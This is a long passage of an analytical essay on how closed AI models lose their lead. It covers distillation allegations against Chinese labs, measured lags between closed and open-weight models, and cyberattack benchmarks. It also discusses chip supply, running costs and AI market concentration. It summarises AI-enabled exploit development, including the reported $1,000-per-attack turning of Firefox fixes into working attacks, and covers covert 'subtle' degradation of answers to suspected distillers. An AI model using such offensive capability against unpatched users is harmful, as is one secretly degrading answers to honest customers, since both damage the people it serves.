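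DeepSeek had answered part of the charge a year before the agencies made it. Its researchers told reviewers of the company's R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3, R1's base model, had trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of OpenAI's influence could therefore have been accidental. For the same reason, a Chinese model identifying itself as ChatGPT is weak evidence of distillation, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

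Moonshot explains its progress differently, crediting much of the gain in efficiency to K3's design and its data and training recipes. That doesn't contradict the agencies, because a company can invent a better architecture and also train it on the answers of another company's model. The Chinese government's standing denial of cyberattacks doesn't settle the matter either, because distillation requires only an account that the seller would have refused if it had known who the customer was, not a break-in.

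Alibaba is the hardest of the six for an outsider to judge. Anthropic's earlier accusation did not include it, but the agencies allege that it distilled several Claude models in late 2025. By then Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its services, so almost any use of Claude by Alibaba, even an engineer asking for help with a bug, would have broken the rules. To prove distillation, Anthropic would have to trace the accounts to Alibaba and show that their questions looked designed to build a training set. Alibaba could rebut the charge by letting an independent auditor inspect its training data. Both companies have commercial reasons not to publish their evidence.

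After a successful distillation, a developer can close the accounts involved, but it can't take back the answers or remove what the student model learned from them. The agencies therefore focus on making future attempts less rewarding. They advise developers to share information about suspicious traffic and to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. The second recommendation in effect encourages the hidden degradation that Anthropic announced for Fable 5, and it carries the same risk to honest customers whom a developer misidentifies.

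### Which incidents become public

The absence of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose there had been ten, and that each had a 5% chance of becoming public by now. The chance that the public would have heard of none is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

Someone who first thought "no thefts" and "ten thefts" equally likely should then lower the probability of ten only from 50% to about 37% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1)). If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, all ten would stay secret only about once in a thousand cases, so the same silence would almost rule out ten thefts. The true chance of a theft becoming public is unknown, but testimony from RAND's national security experts suggests that it is low for thefts by the most capable states.

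Most of the known incidents came to light because the people responsible did things a competent spy would avoid. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu put them on public websites, and Cathedral wrote a report. Ding promoted his start-up to investors. Whoever bugged OpenAI left an object in a meeting room. If an intelligence service copied a weights file and ran it on a closed network, the victim might never notice.

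Victims also choose what to disclose, which probably makes imitation overrepresented in the record relative to theft. Distilling a model requires using the developer's own service, so the developer at least has logs to search. Announcing what it finds does the developer little harm and may even help, by offering a flattering explanation for a rival's success and an argument for tighter controls on chips. Admitting that someone had stolen the weights would alarm customers and investors and invite regulation. OpenAI did not publicly disclose its 2023 intrusion, even though the hacker never reached a model.

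## Measurements of how long a closed model's lead lasts

Release dates and test scores give a fuller record of how long closed models stay ahead than known thefts do, because a developer can keep a theft quiet, while a rival that catches up usually announces it. These data cover every way of catching up but don't show which one a rival used.

### How to date a lag

Researchers measure the lag by choosing a score on a test and counting the days from when a closed model first reached it to when an open-weight model did. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

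Researchers can measure the full length of a closed model's lead only after it ends. Today's best closed model is still ahead, so they instead find an earlier closed model that today's best open-weight model matches, and measure how long ago it was released.

The measured lead of closed models over open-weight ones depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

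### Epoch AI's estimates

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 the group estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by three months on average since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. It later studied January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

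The four-month figure counts some near-ties as ties. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a plausible range of about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Under Epoch's rule, K2.6 could count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro despite its lower score.

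If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. The gap in points suggests something similar. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is worth

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months of progress

A fair estimate is therefore that an open-weight model becomes hard to tell apart from a closed one after four months and draws level after six or seven. The gap also changes with each release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 5 points on 1 September, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

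### Whether the lead is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open-weight developers catch up about twice as fast in each new era of language models. They chose different tests for each era, because developers eventually master any test, and it then no longer shows which models are better. In the era of reasoning models, an updated DeepSeek R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

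The comparison covers only three eras, and the result depends on which closed model the catch-up time is measured from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released within weeks of Opus 4.5, did better on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

The team behind WeirdML, a test made of unusual machine-learning problems, reached the opposite conclusion. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reported that no open-weight model had matched the o1 models on these problems after 11 months. The team's 2026 follow-up, *How far behind are open models?*, covered 17 tests and reported that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since.

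The lead that OpenAI gained with o1-preview lasted 4.3 months, 8.5 months or more than 11 months, depending on the test. Public test questions can end up in training data, and developers can practise on similar ones, so scores can overstate the ability of models from companies that care a great deal about them. Nathan Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that Chinese laboratories care slightly more about scores than American ones do, partly because they need to show investors that they are keeping up.

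The private tests also have faults. To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's models.

The lag in useful work is probably closer to the private figures. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

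Estimates differ even for a single model. Several testers have compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another Artificial Analysis index. Government bodies have also published comparisons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published its own assessment.

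| Tester | What it tested | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Work by agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

AISI's two results suggest that followers do worse on long tasks, where a model has to plan and recover from mistakes. But AISI gives the longer figure less weight because it had only a few simulated networks to test on.

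Trend lines are an even less reliable guide. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the lag on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He then ran the same analysis on 18 tests and found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. Followers had nearly caught up in coding, where they had once been 15 months behind, but had fallen further behind on most other tests. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The evidence fits a lead of roughly three to ten months, with no clear sign that it is disappearing.

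### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months), mostly in turning known flaws into working attacks.

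The selected organisations seem to have benefited. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But some of that increase probably came from spending more on the search, since older models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

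Anthropic had this level of ability nearly to itself for 16 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI found it similar to Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Willison (2026) noted a week later that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview remained clearly better at building attacks, because some comparisons used an early version of it and others used tests too easy to show a difference. Even so, in October Epoch scored the two models only three points apart on its index of cyber skills, at 165 and 162.

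On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch, Anthropic itself put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so customers got most of Fable 5's ability but not its full hacking ability.

Open-weight models took longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models when the British and American institutes tested it together in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

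Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer to the leading closed models in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test that involves known software flaws. This is weak evidence of parity, because Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym too easy to distinguish the best models. On Epoch's broader cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, just below GPT-5.5, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate of the lag on GLM-5.3's index score. Some of the index scores come from only a few tests.

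Z.ai also first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists it among August's open-weight models. A restriction on a model therefore lasts only until its developer decides that publishing is worth more.

By November an open-weight model had roughly caught up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and described it as modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. If K3.1 Pro also equals the older model, open-weight models lagged Mythos Preview by about seven months, from 7 April to 4 November. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could finish AISI's hardest network.

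Competition between closed developers ended most of Anthropic's exclusivity, and its own decision to sell ended more. There is no public evidence that theft played a part. OpenAI is unlikely to have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, so it had presumably already built a comparable model. One company's monopoly on a powerful ability lasts until another closed developer matches it, which may take only weeks. To keep such an ability exclusive for the seven months that open-weight models needed to catch up, the leading developers would all have to restrict their models, by agreement or because a government made them.

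Models that trail the frontier can also do a great deal before they catch up. According to the summary in its *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on people who had not yet received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but that time can run out before an open-weight model reaches the frontier.

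### The months before release

Nearly all these measurements start the clock when a closed model goes on sale, although its developer has had it for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, which is 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Counting to the day Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights gives

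114 days before Fable's release + 148 days after it = 262 days

On that assumption, Anthropic had a model of this class for almost nine months before anybody could download an equivalent. A study that starts from Fable's release would count less than five. (Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, so the distance between the two laboratories was shorter than 262 days. For everyone else it was the full period.)

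The measurements miss some models. Epoch AI warns that closed developers don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition, and that its index covers only models with enough public test results. The measured lag therefore doesn't account for the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using in August, however far ahead it is.

### If the best models were not for sale

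All of these lags come from a period when closed developers sold access to most of what they built. Followers could study the models, and American agencies allege that Chinese companies distilled them on a large scale. It seems to follow that an elite could keep a longer lead by withholding its models, but nobody has measured how fast followers catch up with a model they can't use.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have been so much weaker at hacking than on general tests because Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. If so, closed developers may already have some protection from copying in hacking, the one area where their models often refuse to answer. But CAISI found the reverse pattern in GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall and only four months behind in cyber skills. K3.1 Pro's progress by November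 also suggests that K3's weakness was not hard to fix.

Withholding may not help much for other reasons too. Lambert expects that changes in access to distillation will not determine the balance between open and closed models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes that model's success more simply to Z.ai being very good at its job and having worked on the GLM series since before ChatGPT existed. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, small models gained much of the same mathematical ability through reinforcement learning without a teacher. AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy, so a follower that works only on those may acquire it anyway.

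Withholding a model would also be expensive. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025. Lambert thinks users are also becoming a technical advantage, because developers can train on the problems people bring to their agents every day. A company that stopped selling access before it could earn more by using its model privately would lose revenue to fund its next model and some of the data that would improve it.

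Withholding a model could still lengthen its developer's lead over companies that rely heavily on distillation, but it would do little against a closed rival whose model is already as capable.

### What a short lead is worth

At today's pace, four months buys a modest advantage. The testing organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the work takes a person. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind, and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The closed model can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of

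2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

A closed model's lead matters for a job that takes a person 12 hours, but Mozilla finds that either an open or a closed model will do for jobs that take less than eight.

A short lead could matter far more if AI speeds up AI research. If a laboratory's models made its research ten times as fast, it would make as much progress in four months as it now makes in 40. On Epoch's index, at 14 points a year, that is about 47 points instead of 5. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores 32 points above the original GPT-4 of March 2023. A follower that went through the same acceleration four months later would still be four months behind, but that gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace.

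The reply is that research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. AI can write code and propose ideas faster, but a training run still takes as long as the hardware requires. If w is the share of research time that goes on waiting for experiments, and AI does everything else k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [w + (1 − w) ÷ k]

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | Value of a four-month lead, at today's pace | Value if AI does the rest instantly |
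|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 40 months | No limit |
| 10% | 5.3 | 21 months | 40 months |
| 25% | 3.1 | 12 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 1.8 | 7 months | 8 months |

If laboratories spend half their time waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast AI researchers would only double the pace of research. But better researchers might shorten the wait by choosing more informative experiments, getting the same answer from smaller ones, or making the training code run faster. This bottleneck therefore makes a lasting tenfold speed-up harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

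Followers would face the same bottleneck, and it would be more severe for those with fewer chips, such as Chinese developers. A four-month lead is therefore most useful to a developer that also has more computing power than its rivals, because it can run the experiments needed to turn faster thinking into better models.

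## Data on chips, prices and competition

Computing power matters just as much to someone who has copied a model, because they still need chips to run it. The copy's value therefore depends on how much it costs to run and how much work it can do on the available hardware.

### One copy or a million workers

For a model to answer at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the chips' own fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory. The chips also need room for the conversations in progress, so

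chips needed = (size of weights + working memory) ÷ memory per chip

A model as large as Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. It doesn't fit on a standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, or 1.13 terabytes in total. Eight of the newer B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, hold 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 0.9 for conversations. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $40,000 apiece, eight cost $320,000, and the rest of the server brings the price to very roughly half a million dollars.

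A medium-sized company could afford that, and so could a criminal gang. One server also does more than one person's work, because the chips can read the weights once and use them for many requests together. Suppose it keeps 100 AI agents busy, each producing 50 tokens a second. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps.) A million agents would then need servers costing

1,000,000 ÷ 100 × $500,000 = $5 billion

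before anyone has paid for buildings or electricity.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models, or billions based on cheaper ones. They calculated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production. That many agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now, though delays in building data centres could limit how many can run. Someone with a stolen model and one server could run a hundred agents.

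### The same model at two data centres

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity from satellite pictures. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. Coloured blurs around the fans showed that the blades were turning. Cottier and Bye assumed that the racks held the chips Huawei had been selling four months earlier.

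This method gives about 113,000 chips, which together have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites ran the same model, Colossus 2 could run about 14 times as many copies.

The gap has since widened. By 27 November Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, or 18 times Horinger's capacity. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, so the ratio could be from about 10 to 41. The ratio compares the chips' calculating speed, but the number of agents each site could run also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

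How much an 18-fold advantage matters depends on the job. Suppose two rivals use identical models to look for a way into a computer network, and one can afford 10 attempts while the other can afford 180. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, their chances of getting in are

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% and 1 − 0.99^180 ≈ 84%

If each attempt has a 30% chance, even the poorer rival succeeds 97% of the time. Extra hardware therefore helps most with tasks near the limit of what the model can do. Someone with a copied model gets nearly full use of its easier abilities, including some dangerous ones, but much less of an advantage in a research race or a war.

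Huawei's chips also need more power than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power draw of the site's computers at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. An eight-chip Nvidia B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts and does the work of 20 H100s, so it needs only about 0.7 kilowatts for the same computing. China has plenty of electricity, so this is less of a handicap there than it would be elsewhere.

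### Who has the chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in the United States and over 24 in China. China therefore has more than two-fifths as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only about a seventh as much AI computing power, because it mainly lacks chips.

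The location of chips doesn't show who owns them. Epoch AI lists owners and users separately for the data centres that have held the record for computing capacity since August 2024. The record has doubled every seven months and passed between sites belonging to Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns. Anthropic, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, and the AI developer Reflection all use Colossus 2.

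A few people control the companies at the top of this list. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of them at Google's parent company. Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 25 times that of Horinger.

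Horinger may not be the best measure of what China can build. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has finished a site equipped only with Chinese chips and switched on part of it. If the full gigawatt went to computers as efficient as Horinger's, the site would match about 476,000 H100s, a third of Colossus 2's computing power. But after a broad search in the autumn, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Z.ai's was not one of them, so most of its racks may still be empty.

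Filling such buildings with chips will be hard. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is slower. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect that together these gaps will leave Huawei producing roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips would also get less computing out of each gigabyte.

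Stewart (2026) reports in the newsletter's October issue that trade data suggest $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips, nearly enough to match Horinger even if they were all H100s. Smugglers have to buy each chip and get it across a border, whereas a weights file can be copied for almost nothing.

### Amodei's argument about open weights

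In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes open-weights models without dangerous capabilities as a public good because "they don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them". His argument about power depends on that need for compute.

In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power because of its structure, whatever governments do. He attributes this to the scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve as developers use more computing power. He says publishing weights helps somewhat but only moves power towards "those with the most compute and chips", roughly the frontier laboratories "plus maybe hardware providers". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported the argument in Fortune.

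This argument is convenient for a company that sells closed models, although Amodei includes companies like his own among those with too much power. The data on chips mostly support him. A free copy of K3 does not change the 18-to-1 ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger, or the even larger ratio between Colossus 2 and a university.

He probably has the order wrong, though, and the "maybe" should apply to the laboratories that rent their chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, much of it with companies that own chips it uses. If SpaceX, Google and Amazon stopped supplying it, Anthropic would have few places to run its models, even though they are some of the best in the world.

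### Falling running costs

The best evidence against Amodei is the speed at which AI gets cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter. What remains after a year is

0.53^4 ≈ 0.079

of the original cost, a 13-fold fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that this is four times as fast as the decline for DNA sequencing and six times as fast as for computing itself.

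Their best-known example shows a faster fall than the trend. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost fell more than 700-fold, compared with about 47-fold at a rate of 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates vary just as much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that prices fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance, and another study that found a factor of 24.5 on one maths test but only 3.2 on a harder one. Prices are certainly falling, but the 13-fold rate is an average over very different cases.

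If the trend held and carried over to agents' work, hardware for a million agents of today's ability would cost about $385 million next year instead of $5 billion, and $30 million the year after, which a small country could pay. Owning data centres would therefore not keep a given level of ability scarce for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card have trailed the frontier by a year or less on several tests.

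However, the cost of running a particular stolen model falls by less than a factor of 13, because much of the saving comes from newer, smaller models that do the same work. Better chips and software will reduce the cost of running the old model, but to get the rest of the saving, the thief has to find a new one every year or so. That is easy as long as open-weight developers keep publishing their models.

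The owners of the largest data centres also benefit from falling costs. If a small country becomes able to afford a million agents, SpaceX can run many millions more, and the ratio between them stays the same. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, applies similar reasoning to the market for models. Closed models are getting smarter, and also cheaper at any given level of ability, so he thinks open-weight rivals threaten them less than it appears.

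Amodei is therefore right about contests in which people use AI against each other, but mostly wrong about tasks that need only a certain level of ability. A good enough model can help a citizen read a government budget even if the treasury has a bigger data centre. Cheap AI is valuable to a hospital however much of it Google has. But an investor trading against a bank, or a small army facing a large one, would still lose if the other side ran more copies of the model.

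### Renting chips, and who can refuse

Anyone with a copied model could also rent chips for a short time. Spread over four years, a $500,000 server costs about $14 an hour, and 14 kilowatts of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $1. A thousand servers for a day would therefore cost

1,000 × 24 × $15 = $360,000

or $720,000 if the landlord doubled the price. Under the earlier assumption, that pays for 100,000 agents for a day. Renting makes a short burst of power affordable to people who could never build a data centre, and weakens the link between owning chips and using them.

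A company that rents chips depends on their owner. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, even though the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. In a shortage, chip owners would raise prices or serve their own models and largest customers first. They can also refuse a customer for political reasons or because a government tells them to.

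The American government now restricts some remote use of advanced AI chips by Chinese companies. Its export controls had already restricted shipments of these chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent them in another country and send only data across the border. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*.

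The effect could be large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the delay, since a gloomy forecast helps the case against the rule, but it also has a reason to play the delay down to reassure investors.

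Control over chips can limit what people do with a model even after it has leaked, been distilled or appeared on Hugging Face. No one can make leaked weights secret again, but the owner of a data centre can still end the lease of someone running the model.

The rule on renting chips works only if the provider knows who its customer is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without something like the identity checks that banks perform, the United States can't enforce its existing chip policies or even find out how companies get around them. A Chinese laboratory could rent through a front company, much as distillers allegedly buy chatbot accounts through resellers, though a large, steady customer for thousands of chips is harder to disguise than a few thousand accounts. The rule doesn't cover chips already in China, and because it concerns significant amounts of computing,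 it is unlikely to affect someone who needs only one server to run a stolen model.

The rule also gives officials power over chips they don't own. They gain a say over who can train a model in Malaysia, while American data-centre companies and their partners abroad may lose customers. A president could use that authority to decide which foreign laboratories keep up.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

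Copying threatens model owners' profits only if they make any, and in 2023 there was good reason to expect very large ones. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everybody more cheaply than two can.

The argument depends on fixed costs. If training costs F, each million tokens costs c to produce, and the company sells Q million tokens, then

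average cost = F ÷ Q + c

If training costs F = $1 billion, serving a million tokens costs c = $1, and the market is a billion units of a million tokens each, a single company's average cost is $2 per unit. If two companies split the market, each has to pay for training, so each has an average cost of $3. If competition drives the price down to $1, neither recovers its training cost, and a sensible investor wouldn't fund the second company.

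Vipra and Korinek added that leaders have first-mover advantages and that talent, data and computing power are in short supply. They also feared a dominant developer would extend its power to the businesses that use its model. But they expected intense competition behind the frontier and thought open models would reduce the danger of concentration.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that competition from followers is enough to prevent a monopoly. Building the best model is extremely expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. In the example, a follower that spends $50 million and wins half the market has an average cost of $1.10, well below the price the leader needs to charge. The leader can charge extra only until a competitor has an equivalent model.

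They expect this to continue because of the scaling laws, the same ones Amodei cites for the opposite conclusion. Returns to computing power diminish steeply. If a model's error rate is proportional to computing power raised to −0.05, a rival with a tenth as much ends up with an error rate

10^0.05 ≈ 1.12

times the leader's, or 12% higher. Better methods then close the gap. Amodei can answer that 12% may decide whether an agent finishes a long task or fails halfway, and that the leader keeps all the extra chips for running the model. Goldstein and Salib have the better argument about prices for ordinary work, and Amodei about power at the frontier.

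They also doubt that leaders gain much from having more users. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning in virtual environments that engineers build, so user data matters less. Lambert thinks customers' work with agents has since become useful training material, which would weaken this argument.

The number of companies doesn't fully support either side. OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023. Training costs have since grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the frontier has three strong American competitors, with Meta and Musk's xAI somewhat behind. If this were a natural monopoly, some of them should have dropped out by now, though investors' willingness to fund losses may have delayed that. Vipra and Korinek did allow for a small number of leading producers. Chinese developers also compete from behind, and K3 approached American frontier performance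 at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Margins are better evidence of competition than falling prices, because even a monopolist lowers its prices when its costs collapse. Anthropic's computing bill now runs at close to $40 billion a year, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the company has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025. Computing may therefore take up to about 60% of its revenue. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different sources and dates and part of the bill pays for training future models. It suggests that Anthropic keeps a fair amount of each sale but passes most of the money on to suppliers. Nvidia, by comparison, reported a gross margin of 75% for the year to January 2025.

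If developers lose too much of their profit to copying, they may stop paying to develop frontier models. A company that spends $2 billion on a model and leads for four months has to earn $500 million a month above its running costs to recover that money before its lead ends. Goldstein and Salib therefore think a little market power could be good for customers, as with patents, and advise governments not to regulate prices yet.

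The essay deliberately leaves out the markets for chips, electricity and cloud computing. It describes a possible future in which AI companies have enormous revenues and very thin profit margins, reduce wealth inequality, and are still immensely powerful.

### Who gets the money after copying

Once others can run a copy of a model, the profit on it depends on how scarce chips are. The server in the earlier example produces 18 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $0.79 per million for hardware and $0.06 for electricity. Suppose the developer of a closed model charges $5 per million tokens. If rivals get the weights and can buy as many chips as they like, competition pushes the price down to about $0.85. If chips are short, the price might fall only to $3, because customers bid against each other for the available servers.

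| Per million tokens | Closed model | Copied model, plentiful chips | Copied model, scarce chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $5.00 | $0.85 | $3.00 |
| Model owner gets | $4.15 | $0 | $0 |
| Chip owner gets | $0.79 | $0.79 | $2.94 |
| Power supplier gets | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.06 |

(The model owner's $4.15 still has to cover training and staff, and real servers stand idle some of the time.)

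Copying takes away the model owner's rent whether chips are plentiful or scarce. All of it goes to customers when chips are plentiful, but data-centre owners take about half when chips are scarce. Sevilla's finding that demand is outgrowing supply suggests that the scarce-chip case is closer to present conditions.

Chip owners lose the extra income from scarcity once factories catch up with demand, and their hardware soon becomes obsolete. Nvidia already faces a serious competitor in Google's TPUs, whose shipments, measured by computing power, doubled in a single quarter. While memory remains the bottleneck, some of the extra income should go to memory makers.

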